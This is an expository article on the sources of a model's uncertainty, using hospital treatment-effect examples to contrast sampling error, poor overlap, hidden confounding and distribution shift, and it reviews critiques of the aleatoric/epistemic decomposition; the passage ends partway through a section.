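# Telling apart the sources of a model's ignorance: sampling error, poor overlap, hidden confounding and distribution shift

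## Four ways a model can fail to know

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how far off a model's estimate might be. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use models trained on past records to help decide whom to treat, release or house, and anyone who acts on such an estimate needs to know when to distrust it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the goal as systems that "know what they don't know". A model usually reports a single number for its uncertainty, but an estimate can go wrong for several unrelated reasons, and some of them don't affect that number.

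Take a group of patients with the same recorded features: the same age band, diagnosis and test results. Call that set of features x. Doctors gave half of these patients a treatment. Of the treated, 60% recovered; of the untreated, 40%. A model trained on the records reports that for patients with features x the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.20. Beside that figure it prints an uncertainty score, which is supposed to be larger when the estimate is shakier. Then a new patient with features x arrives. The +0.20 may be wrong for this patient because:

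- the records contain only a few patients with features x;
- doctors treated almost nobody with features x (which would change the half-and-half split above);
- doctors chose whom to treat by something they never wrote down, and that something also affects recovery;
- the new patient comes from a different hospital, or a later year.

### What the +0.20 is meant to measure

A predictive distribution lists the possible outcomes for a case with features x and gives each a probability. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) uses the notation P(Y | x), where Y is the outcome. Here Y is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so the probability of recovery determines the whole distribution. As long as doctors keep treating half of these patients, that probability is 0.50, the average of 0.60 and 0.40.

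An effect needs more notation. For each patient, write Y(1) for the outcome if doctors treat and Y(0) for the outcome if they do not. These are the patient's potential outcomes. Only one of them ever happens, so nobody can read off a single patient's effect, however good the records. What one can hope to estimate is an average over patients who look alike on paper:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

This is the treatment effect at x, also called the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. The propensity, e(x), is the probability that a patient with features x received the treatment. In the example it is 0.5.

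The records give recovery rates among the treated and the untreated, and τ(x) is about what would happen to everybody under each choice. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, list three assumptions for getting from one to the other:

- Same population: the new patient comes from the same distribution as the patients in the records.
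- Overlap: patients with features x had a real chance of being in either group, so e(x) is above 0 and below 1.
- No hidden confounding: among patients with the same x, who got the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes, as if doctors had tossed a coin.

(There is a fourth, mostly bookkeeping, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, spell out: a treated patient's recorded outcome is that patient's Y(1), and treating one patient does not alter another's outcome. A vaccine would break it. Assume here that it holds.)

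Overlap guarantees that the patients with features x include both treated and untreated people. With no hidden confounding, the treated patients are a fair sample of all patients with features x, so their recovery rate, 0.60, is the rate we would see if all of these patients were treated. By the same reasoning, the rate would be 0.40 if none were treated. The difference is 0.20, and it applies to the new patient under the same-population assumption. Statisticians call an effect identified when the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions determine its value, so that unlimited data would reveal it.

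Having too few patients causes error even when all the assumptions hold. Poor overlap, hidden confounding and distribution shift each violate one of them. Jesson and colleagues group the same four problems into insufficient similarity, insufficient overlap and insufficient context, with insufficient similarity covering both small samples and changed populations.

### The same estimate, wrong in different ways

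Suppose the records hold 20 patients with features x, ten treated and ten not. The 60% and 40% are then six recoveries among the treated and four among the untreated. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10), about 0.22, and the 95% interval runs from −0.23 to +0.63, so the treatment could still do serious harm. With 1,000 patients in each group, the same percentages give an interval of +0.16 to +0.24. This uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks with more of the same data.

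Sampling error can be large even in models that seem sound. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them. They then refitted each version 10,000 times on resampled data to see how much the predicted risks for the same five people varied. For one person, the model built on 500 patients estimated the risk of death at 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A treatment effect is a difference between two such risks, so it contains the error in both.

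Now suppose there are 1,000 patients with features x, but doctors treat 1% of them instead of half. With only ten treated patients, the interval for the effect is about −0.11 to +0.51, even though the recovery rate of the 990 untreated patients is known to within three percentage points. If doctors treated nobody with features x, overlap would fail completely, and the 60% recovery rate among treated patients could not be computed. Any effect the model still reported would depend on treated patients with other features and on how the model extrapolates from them to x. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) notes that overlap gets harder to satisfy the longer treatment lasts. For example, if doctors decided by coin toss each month, only one patient in 64 would receive the drug six months in a row.

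Hidden confounding is harder to see, because the arithmetic goes through without a hitch. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, lists things doctors act on that most databases lack: frailty, cognitive impairment, the patient's own preferences. Take frailty. Say that half the patients with features x are robust and half are frail, that robust patients recover 70% of the time and frail ones 30%, and that the treatment does nothing at all. Judging by eye, doctors treat three in four of the robust patients and one in four of the frail. Among 2,000 patients the recoveries are:

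| | Robust | Frail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 525 of 750 (70%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Untreated | 175 of 250 (70%) | 225 of 750 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The last column reproduces the running example, and the true effect is zero. Confounding can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If doctors had treated mainly the frail, in the same three-to-one proportion, the same 60% and 40% could occur with a true effect of +0.30. Untreated recovery would be 45% for robust patients and 25% for frail ones, and treatment would add 30 points to each. These cases can't be distinguished from the records, which lack the two middle columns, and more records of the same kind would only make the 60% and 40% more precise.

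Something like this seems to have happened with beta-blockers, drugs for patients whose hearts pump weakly. In randomised trials, mortality with the drug was 0.69 times mortality without it, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.88. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, looked for the same benefit in British health records covering 8,076 people who started the drug and 409,254 who did not. Three statistical methods adjusted for 39 recorded variables. A fourth analysis fed each patient's whole recorded history to a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The estimated ratios ranged from 1.03 to 1.18, which would make the drug useless or harmful. Their intervals were fairly narrow, and the lowest began at 0.93, above the trial interval's upper limit of 0.88.

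Fan and colleagues also ran a simulation on the same patients in which they set the confounders themselves. With all five confounders available, the methods came close to the true ratio of 0.61, but with two withheld, one method's estimate rose to 0.78. They conclude that in the real records, the effects of the drug were mixed up with doctors' reasons for prescribing it. This probably explains most of the difference from the trial results, though the British patients may also have differed from those in the trials.

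Such a difference would break the same-population assumption. At a second hospital with better nursing, 55% of untreated patients with features x might recover, compared with 60% of treated ones. The effect there would be +0.05, and no number of records from the first hospital would reveal it. This is an outcome shift, because the relation between features and outcome has changed. In a covariate shift, that relation stays the same, but the new hospital's patients may have features that hardly occur in the training data. Shifts can also occur over time. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation after they went into routine use. None kept the performance it had shown in validation, although nobody had altered the models. Their predicted risks tended to drift away from observed rates before they got worse at ranking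 patients.

### Predicting under old habits and predicting under new ones

If the hospital in the frailty table changes nothing, about 600 of the next 1,000 patients with features x whom its doctors pick for treatment will recover, so new records will match the model's prediction. If the hospital instead trusts the +0.20 estimate and treats every patient with features x, half of them will be robust and half frail, so 50% will recover, the same overall share as before. Hidden confounding can leave a model's predictions accurate while doctors keep choosing patients as they always have, but it makes the model wrong about what happens when they stop.

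Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, distinguish ordinary prediction from counterfactual prediction, which estimates causal effects. An algorithm can measure the accuracy of its ordinary predictions by checking them against recorded outcomes. It cannot check a causal estimate this way, because the other potential outcome never occurred. They conclude that "no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of causal inferences from observational data". They allow an exception for systems whose rules are known, which is not the case in medicine. In the board game Go, for example, a program can work out what would follow from any move.

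Even without hidden confounding, an accurate forecast can lead to bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the centre decides to reserve the therapy for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds it from the people it would have helped.

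An invented example shows why monitoring misses this. Suppose that while everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast ones survive six months. When doctors stop giving it to the fast group, that group's survival drops to 30%. A common measure of a model's quality is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. If the two groups are equal in size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the policy change, even though more patients die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model was useless for those decisions. If it gives a group a 50% chance of survival, and 50% still survive once doctors act on the forecast, then acting on it did not change that group's survival rate.

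Passive prediction is also vulnerable, because it depends on past practice continuing. Liu and colleagues give the example of risk scores in American courts. A tool trained on defendants from before a bail reform or a new programme of pretrial services can overstate the risk of defendants who benefit from the change. A forecast that pools past cases regardless of what was done in each becomes outdated when practice changes. Separate forecasts for Y(1) and Y(0) would be more reliable after such a change, provided their assumptions are sound.

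### Why it matters which one it is

The usual response to a wide interval is to collect more data, which works for sampling error, although halving the interval takes four times as many patients. It helps much less with poor overlap, since at a propensity of 1% the hospital must collect a hundred more patients with features x to gain one treated one. It would do better to look for treated patients with those features elsewhere, perhaps at a clinic whose doctors prescribe the drug more freely. More of the same records don't reduce hidden confounding, so the hospital has to start recording frailty or run a trial. If the patient comes from a different population, the hospital needs data from that population on both treated and untreated patients.

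The width of an interval alone does not show why it is wide. In *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods for bounding an effect combine uncertainty from a limited sample with uncertainty from what was not measured. A decision-maker then cannot tell whether to collect more of the same data or measure something new. In the meantime, doctors can decline to follow the model, as Jesson and colleagues suggest, and rely on a specialist's opinion or a safe default treatment.

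Analysts need to choose new variables carefully. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight predicts infant death very well, so an automatic procedure will adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers. An analyst who adjusts for birthweight can therefore conclude that smoking protects small babies. Ruling out birthweight requires knowledge of what causes what, which the data do not supply.

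A randomised trial avoids hidden confounding and poor overlap. Its designers assign treatment at random, so frailty cannot influence who receives it, and they set the propensity themselves, which ensures overlap. However, *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) notes that single trials are generally too small to model many patient characteristics at once. A trial might enrol only a couple of dozen people with features x, which would again give an interval from −0.23 to +0.63. Distribution shift also remains possible, because the trial enrols patients at particular hospitals in particular years.

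## What a single uncertainty score measures

A common way to compute an uncertainty score is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how far their predictions differ. Bayesian methods instead put a probability distribution on the weights of one network, and each draw from that distribution acts as a separate model. Both approaches produce several predictions for the same input, and researchers usually divide the uncertainty in them into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains for a given input even if the true outcome probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities.

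The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning, but their current use in the field owes much to Kendall and Gal (2017), *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They studied networks that label each pixel of an image or estimate its distance, partly motivated by a fatal crash in 2016 in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model produced the data, which they said could be removed with enough data.

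### Two formulas for the same split

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways to do the arithmetic, one with variances and one with entropies. Suppose several models each predict the probability that a patient with features x recovers, while doctors go on treating half of such patients. Write p_m for the prediction of model m and p̄ for the average prediction. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and it is always true that

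p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + average of (p_m − p̄)²

The left side is the total. The first term on the right is the variance that each model predicts, averaged over the models, and serves as the aleatoric estimate. The last term is the variance of the predictions around their own average. It measures disagreement and serves as the epistemic estimate. For outcomes of any kind, such as blood pressure, the same rule reads

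Var(Y | x) = E_θ[Var(Y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ])

Here θ stands for the parameters of one model, and the subscript means that the average or variance runs over the models.

The other version replaces variance with entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The split is

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I(Y; θ | x)

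The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model. It is the average number of bits we would learn from the patient's outcome about which model is right.

Compare three models that all predict 0.5 with three that predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Average variance | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
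| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The two rows have the same total. In the first row, the models all gave the outcome the same probability, so observing it doesn't change their weights. In the second row, if each model starts with a weight of one third and the patient recovers, the weight of the model that predicted 0.9 rises to 0.6 and that of the model that predicted 0.1 falls to 0.07. Uncertainty about which model is right drops from 1.58 bits to 1.23, and the difference is the 0.35 in the table.

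Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% based on little data. They add that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. A doctor who must act today faces a predicted 50% chance of recovery in both rows of the table. The source matters for what to do next, because in the second row it may be worth finding out which model is right.

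The split does this well in favourable conditions. Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 points, most of them in three clusters along a line, with noise that varied from place to place. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new observations would be most informative, but total entropy did not identify those gaps. They then used each score to choose which points to add to the training data. Mutual information led to better predictions than total entropy on two toy problems and similar predictions on a third.

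### What agreement would have to mean

People who use such scores are tempted to reason that if the models hardly disagree, they must know the answer. This follows only if three things are true:

- The models span the possibilities that are still live, given the data.
- Their average is unbiased, so that it has no error in common to all of them.
- The training data represent the case at hand.

Sampling error can make the first premise false. In the hospital example, ten treated patients had features x, and six of them recovered. Three networks that start from different random weights but train on the same ten outcomes may all predict a recovery rate near 0.60. Their disagreement is then close to zero, although the standard error of that rate is 0.15. Another ten patients could easily have produced a rate of 0.50 or 0.70, but no model in the ensemble represents those possibilities. Poor overlap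 can also make the premise false. If doctors treated nobody with features x, each network extrapolates a recovery rate from treated patients with other features, and networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same way.

Hidden confounding makes the average a biased estimate of the treatment effect. In the frailty example, the treatment had no effect, but every model trained on enough patients gives the same wrong estimate of +0.20.

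A shift between hospitals breaks the last premise. At the second hospital, 55% of untreated patients recover, but models from the first hospital still all predict 0.40. Only the relation between features and outcome has changed, so the same inputs produce the same predictions, and any score computed from those predictions is also unchanged. Unusual inputs are easier to detect because models' predictions often diverge when they extrapolate, which is why researchers use disagreement to identify such inputs.

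### Bias that turns up as noise

Models can share a bias even without hidden confounding. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error: even the best model of the chosen type differs from the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve.
- Estimation bias: the models that training produces differ, on average, from that best model. Finite data cause this, as does regularisation, the set of techniques that keep a network from fitting every wiggle in its training data.
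- Data uncertainty: another sample of the same size would have led to a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: another random starting point, or another order of the training cases, would have led to a different model.
- Distributional uncertainty: the cases in use come from a different distribution than the training data.

Hidden confounding is not on the list because all five items concern predicting Y from x, and confounding can leave that prediction unaffected.

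The bias-variance decomposition shows which of these a measure of disagreement could pick up. Write f(x) for the true average outcome at x, f̂(x) for the prediction of one trained model, f̄(x) for the average prediction over all the datasets and training runs that might have occurred, and σ²(x) for the variance of the noise. For squared error,

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

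The terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance. Disagreement among models can estimate the variance, but it gives no information about the bias, because an error that all the models share doesn't make them disagree. Computing the bias requires f(x), the quantity the models are meant to estimate.

The error from bias doesn't vanish from the score, however. It ends up in the estimate of the noise, and the reason lies in how networks learn that estimate. Kendall and Gal's networks output two numbers for each input, a prediction ŷ and a noise variance s², and training minimises

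(y − ŷ)² / (2s²) + ½ log s²

The network learns s² without being given the true noise level. A larger s² reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithm in the loss penalises large values of s². For a given prediction, the s² that minimises the average loss is the average squared error, whatever caused the error. So if the prediction at x is systematically off, s² tends towards σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))². If there is no noise and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a noise variance of 0.25.

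Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this by training an ensemble of ten networks on artificial data. The true curve oscillates fast with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is smooth and very noisy on the right. The regularised networks smoothed over the oscillations, so their predictions on the left were clearly wrong, yet the ensemble reported a lot of noise and low epistemic uncertainty there. A user who trusted those two numbers would conclude that the outcomes were random and that further work on the model was pointless, when a better model could have predicted them almost perfectly. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases, the networks disagreed less, even where their predictions stayed wrong.

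### What a new random start leaves out

Ensembles also miss part of the variance. For datasets D and random training choices γ, Jiménez and colleagues divide it as follows:

Var(f̂) = E_D[Var_γ(f̂)] + Var_D(E_γ[f̂])

The first term is procedural uncertainty, the average variance between training runs on a fixed dataset. The second is data uncertainty, the variance between datasets after averaging over random starts. The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same data and differ only in their random choices, so their disagreement estimates only the first term. The three networks that settled near 0.60 are an extreme case, with almost no procedural uncertainty but a lot of data uncertainty.

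With artificial data, one can measure both variance and bias. The researchers drew 20 fresh datasets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the resulting 200 networks with the ensemble. At 100 training cases, the variance among the 200 was 0.041 on average, while the ensemble's estimate was 0.007. At 500 cases, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. The bias was larger than one would expect from either of the ensemble's estimates. At 100 cases, its predictions were off by about 0.15 on average, while a variance of 0.007 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.08.

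One remedy is to train each model on a different random resample of the records, as Riley and colleagues did for their heart-attack patients. This restores some data uncertainty, and for the ten treated patients it would recover roughly the right standard error. But a resample can't contain a kind of patient who is missing from the records. Resampling also didn't help much in the artificial example, where an ensemble trained on resamples had a variance of 0.006, no more than the ordinary ensemble.

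Jiménez and colleagues advise people in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, to check for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to use several methods. The lower-bound rule fits ensembles, but their own results include exceptions. With 100 training cases, two Bayesian methods gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2 for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve. A user who didn't know the true curve would have trouble telling that failure from an accurate estimate of high uncertainty.

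### Whether the two numbers differ

If noise estimates absorb bias, the aleatoric and epistemic scores may not measure separate things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods they reimplemented produce a set or distribution of predictions that the entropy formula can split into the two scores. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between the scores, which is 1 if both put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

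Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so models have fewer of them to learn from. The researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two scores with a correlation of only 0.15 by dropping the formula and pairing two unrelated methods, one that measures distance from the training data and one that uses the output of an ordinary single network.

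Applied work has also found high correlations. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If blurry photographs also tend to show rare objects, then two perfect estimates would correlate too. Conversely, a method could report the total under both names, and each copy would still track its supposed target. They proposed changing one source at a time. Training on anything from 1% to 100% of the data should move the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric one alone, and shuffling a growing share of the labels should do the reverse.

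For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic score passed because shuffling labels barely affected it (correlation 0.015). The aleatoric score failed because it changed with the amount of training data (0.947), which should not affect it. An ensemble that started from a trained network and was then trained on CIFAR-10 failed both tests, with correlations above 0.9. This may explain part of the 2024 result on ImageNet, for which Mucsányi and colleagues also started from a trained network. De Jong and colleagues' tests work on whole datasets, so even a pass does not show that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is right for an individual patient.

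A more direct check requires knowing the right answer. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves from known random processes. This let them calculate how much noise there was and which curves remained plausible given the data. Mucsányi is one of the paper's authors. They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks and found that:

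- The rank correlation with the true value ran from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric scores and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic ones.
- The true noise and the true spread of plausible curves themselves had a correlation of 0.42. For an ordinary ensemble of networks, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the truth.
- Every method's epistemic score tracked the spread of plausible curves better than it tracked the expected excess error of the model in use, which includes that model's bias.

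The second finding makes the problem look milder than it did in 2024, although these tasks involved numerical outcomes in tables, while the earlier ones involved classifying photographs. The third is consistent with Jiménez and colleagues' point that methods can estimate spread fairly well and still miss the error that all plausible versions of the model share.

The problem may be worse in larger networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier work in which epistemic estimates vanished as networks grew, leaving a total that was almost entirely aleatoric. One response is to avoid deriving both estimates from the same predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict the model's reducible error and another to predict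 how ambiguous a case is. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. But the training targets for ambiguity came from sources such as disagreement among several annotators of the same item. A hospital has only one outcome per patient, so it has no such target.

### Two words for many quantities

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) think the trouble starts with vocabulary, because researchers have only two words for the many quantities they want to discuss. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, the spread of outcomes in the training data, the spread in the test data, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can all differ. If half of the patients with features x recover at the hospital that supplied the training records,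 and 90% do at the hospital that tests the model, the spread is 1 bit in the training data and 0.47 bits in the test data.

"Epistemic uncertainty" also has several meanings, including the drop in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, the spread of the model's parameters, and the mutual information. Parameters can vary widely while predictions hardly change, since many settings of a network's weights give the same output. The mutual information is only an estimate of the drop that unlimited data would bring, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a model that has no records yet and assigns equal probability to every recovery rate from 0 to 1 has a total entropy of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.28 bits. If the true rate is 0.5, unlimited data will not reduce the entropy at all; if it is 0.9, they will reduce it by 0.53 bits. The mutual information is wrong in both cases because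 it averages the reduction over every rate to which the model gives probability.

Bickford Smith and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations with models simple enough for exact calculation. When data were scarce, mutual information poorly predicted the eventual drop in entropy. It better predicted how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, which may be why it works for choosing new training cases. They suggest that the entanglement others have measured comes partly from this same inaccuracy in estimates made from limited data.

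Their alternative starts from a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action is given each outcome. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the action that looks best under current beliefs. If the action is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error, this gives the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it gives the entropy. Two people with different decisions to make may therefore need different measures of uncertainty for the same patient. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss when new data arrive, so its value depends on which data those are. They write that uncertainty by itself is "not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model". The model's actual performance is a separate quantity that only outside data can measure.

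Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also start from the loss but keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". For any suitable loss, they define aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that remains once the true probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning them. Logarithmic loss reproduces the entropy formula, while a loss that counts only wrong guesses gives a cruder measure. If three models predict recovery with probabilities 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, the epistemic score under logarithmic loss, which is the mutual information, is 0.11 bits. The cruder epistemic score is zero because all three probabilities are above 0.5, so every model's best guess is recovery.

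In the experiments, the best version depended on the task. When a model may decline to answer, the total uncertainty should use the same loss used to judge the answers. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the crude score was best for choosing which cases to label next. These results are a reasonable defence of the split as a working tool, since the epistemic score can rank cases usefully for a stated purpose without capturing everything a model doesn't know.

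An uncertainty score has to be tested for each use. In *probly*, which introduces a software package of that name, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared scores for choosing which cases to label, a task that seems well suited to epistemic uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty, and most methods failed to beat an ordinary model that picked cases at random. The strongest methods on those datasets capture only aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic. The researchers suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where a new label is informative. They also allow that the epistemic estimates may be the problem, rather than the idea of using epistemic uncertainty to choose cases. A hospital deciding which records to collect next should try both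 total and epistemic uncertainty on its own data before relying on either.

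## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes

The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty assumes that more information would reduce it, just as a hospital that asks which records to collect next assumes that some records would help. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. One of its examples is the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili faces two possibilities, as with a coin toss, but can easily find out which is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a September 2026 paper, still describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that "more data or computation" can in principle reduce.

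But a dictionary is a different source of data. A person who has read only Swahili weather reports could read a million more without seeing the word. Whether more data would help depends on where they come from, which the definition doesn't specify.

### A bit that the training data never reveal

Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof's construction, each case has an input X and a label, both 0 or 1. A hidden bit J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, is the same for all cases. The training cases all have X = 0, and their labels are fair coin flips independent of J. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, where it equals J.

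For a hospital version, suppose that doctors have never given a new drug to anybody with features x, and that the drug cures either all such patients or none of them. X = 0 means untreated, X = 1 means treated, and J is whether the drug works. Of the untreated patients, 40% recover in either case. (Young's coin flips would make it 50%, but any rate will do if it is the same for both values of J.)

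At first, the prediction at X = 1 has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing J would remove all of it, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term, the mutual information between the label and J, is the full bit. A million training cases at X = 0 leave the odds on J even, because labels there have the same distribution whatever J is. A single label at X = 1 then reveals J and removes the whole bit.

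Young's inconsistency theorem can be laid out like this:

1. The measure: epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown truth, and the rest of the total is aleatoric.
2. The definition: epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data, and the rest of the total is aleatoric.
3. In the construction, the mutual information makes up the whole total.
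4. In the construction, no amount of training data reduces that total.
5. So the same bit is wholly epistemic by the measure and wholly aleatoric by the definition, and the two cannot both be right.

Anyone who keeps the definition has to call the bit aleatoric, although one observation would remove it. The alternative is to keep the measure and accept epistemic uncertainty that no training set can reduce. The proof takes only a few lines, and Young doesn't claim to have originated the idea, which earlier critics had stated informally.

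### More data or different data

Young's solution is to say which data one has in mind. An acquisition class is a set of ways of collecting data, such as "more records from this hospital" or "more records from this hospital, plus a trial". Write EU(n) for the epistemic term after n training cases, EU_same for the lowest value it could reach with unlimited further cases from the same source, and EU_wider for the lowest value it could reach if other sources were allowed too. Uncertainty then has three parts:

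- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows J;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, EU(n) − EU_same, which more of the same data would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, EU_same − EU_wider, which only data from elsewhere would remove.

If even the wider choice of sources leaves something, EU_wider is what remains.

Suppose that in a noisy version of the construction, the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, as if the drug cured either 90% of patients or 10%. Young measures uncertainty in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 are aleatoric and 0.368 are mechanism-reducible. The sample-reducible part is zero. A hospital that saw only the epistemic figure of 0.368 might order more records, but it needs data from a few treated patients. More records wouldn't help here, just as they wouldn't help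 with hidden confounding.

Young also derives what a new observation Z is worth for predicting an outcome Y*, given the data D already in hand. On average,

fall in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y*, D)

The first term on the right is how much we learn about J from Z. The second is how much we would still learn about J from Z if we already knew Y*. Suppose J consists of two unrelated bits, one for whether the drug works in young patients and one for whether it works in old ones, and Y* is the outcome of a young patient. Treating an old patient reveals one bit about J whether or not we have already seen Y*, so the difference between the two terms is zero. A rule that picks whichever observation is most informative about J can therefore spend money on observations that don't help predict Y*.

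In the original construction, the first term is zero for any case with X = 0, so such cases can never lower the epistemic term. In related problems, they can even raise it. Young compared two families of random curves that behave identically over the training range, but one varies more widely outside it. Just beyond that range, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra points narrowed each family's forecast, so the two forecasts overlapped less, and an outcome there would have been stronger evidence of which family was right.

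This does not mean that the predictions got worse. Extra data never raise the total entropy on average, so any rise in the epistemic part comes with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. Young's claim that sampling more of the same distribution is "worth at most zero" holds only for the epistemic term, and such data may still sharpen the forecast.

### Whether anyone means the definition literally

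An obvious objection is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. The texts offer support for this. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* refers to "additional information", discusses what "reducible" means, and notes that the answer depends on the setting. In a table note, Kendall and Gal made an exception for inputs unlike the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) claims the reduction only with infinite data that sufficiently cover the input space and a model flexible enough to fit them.

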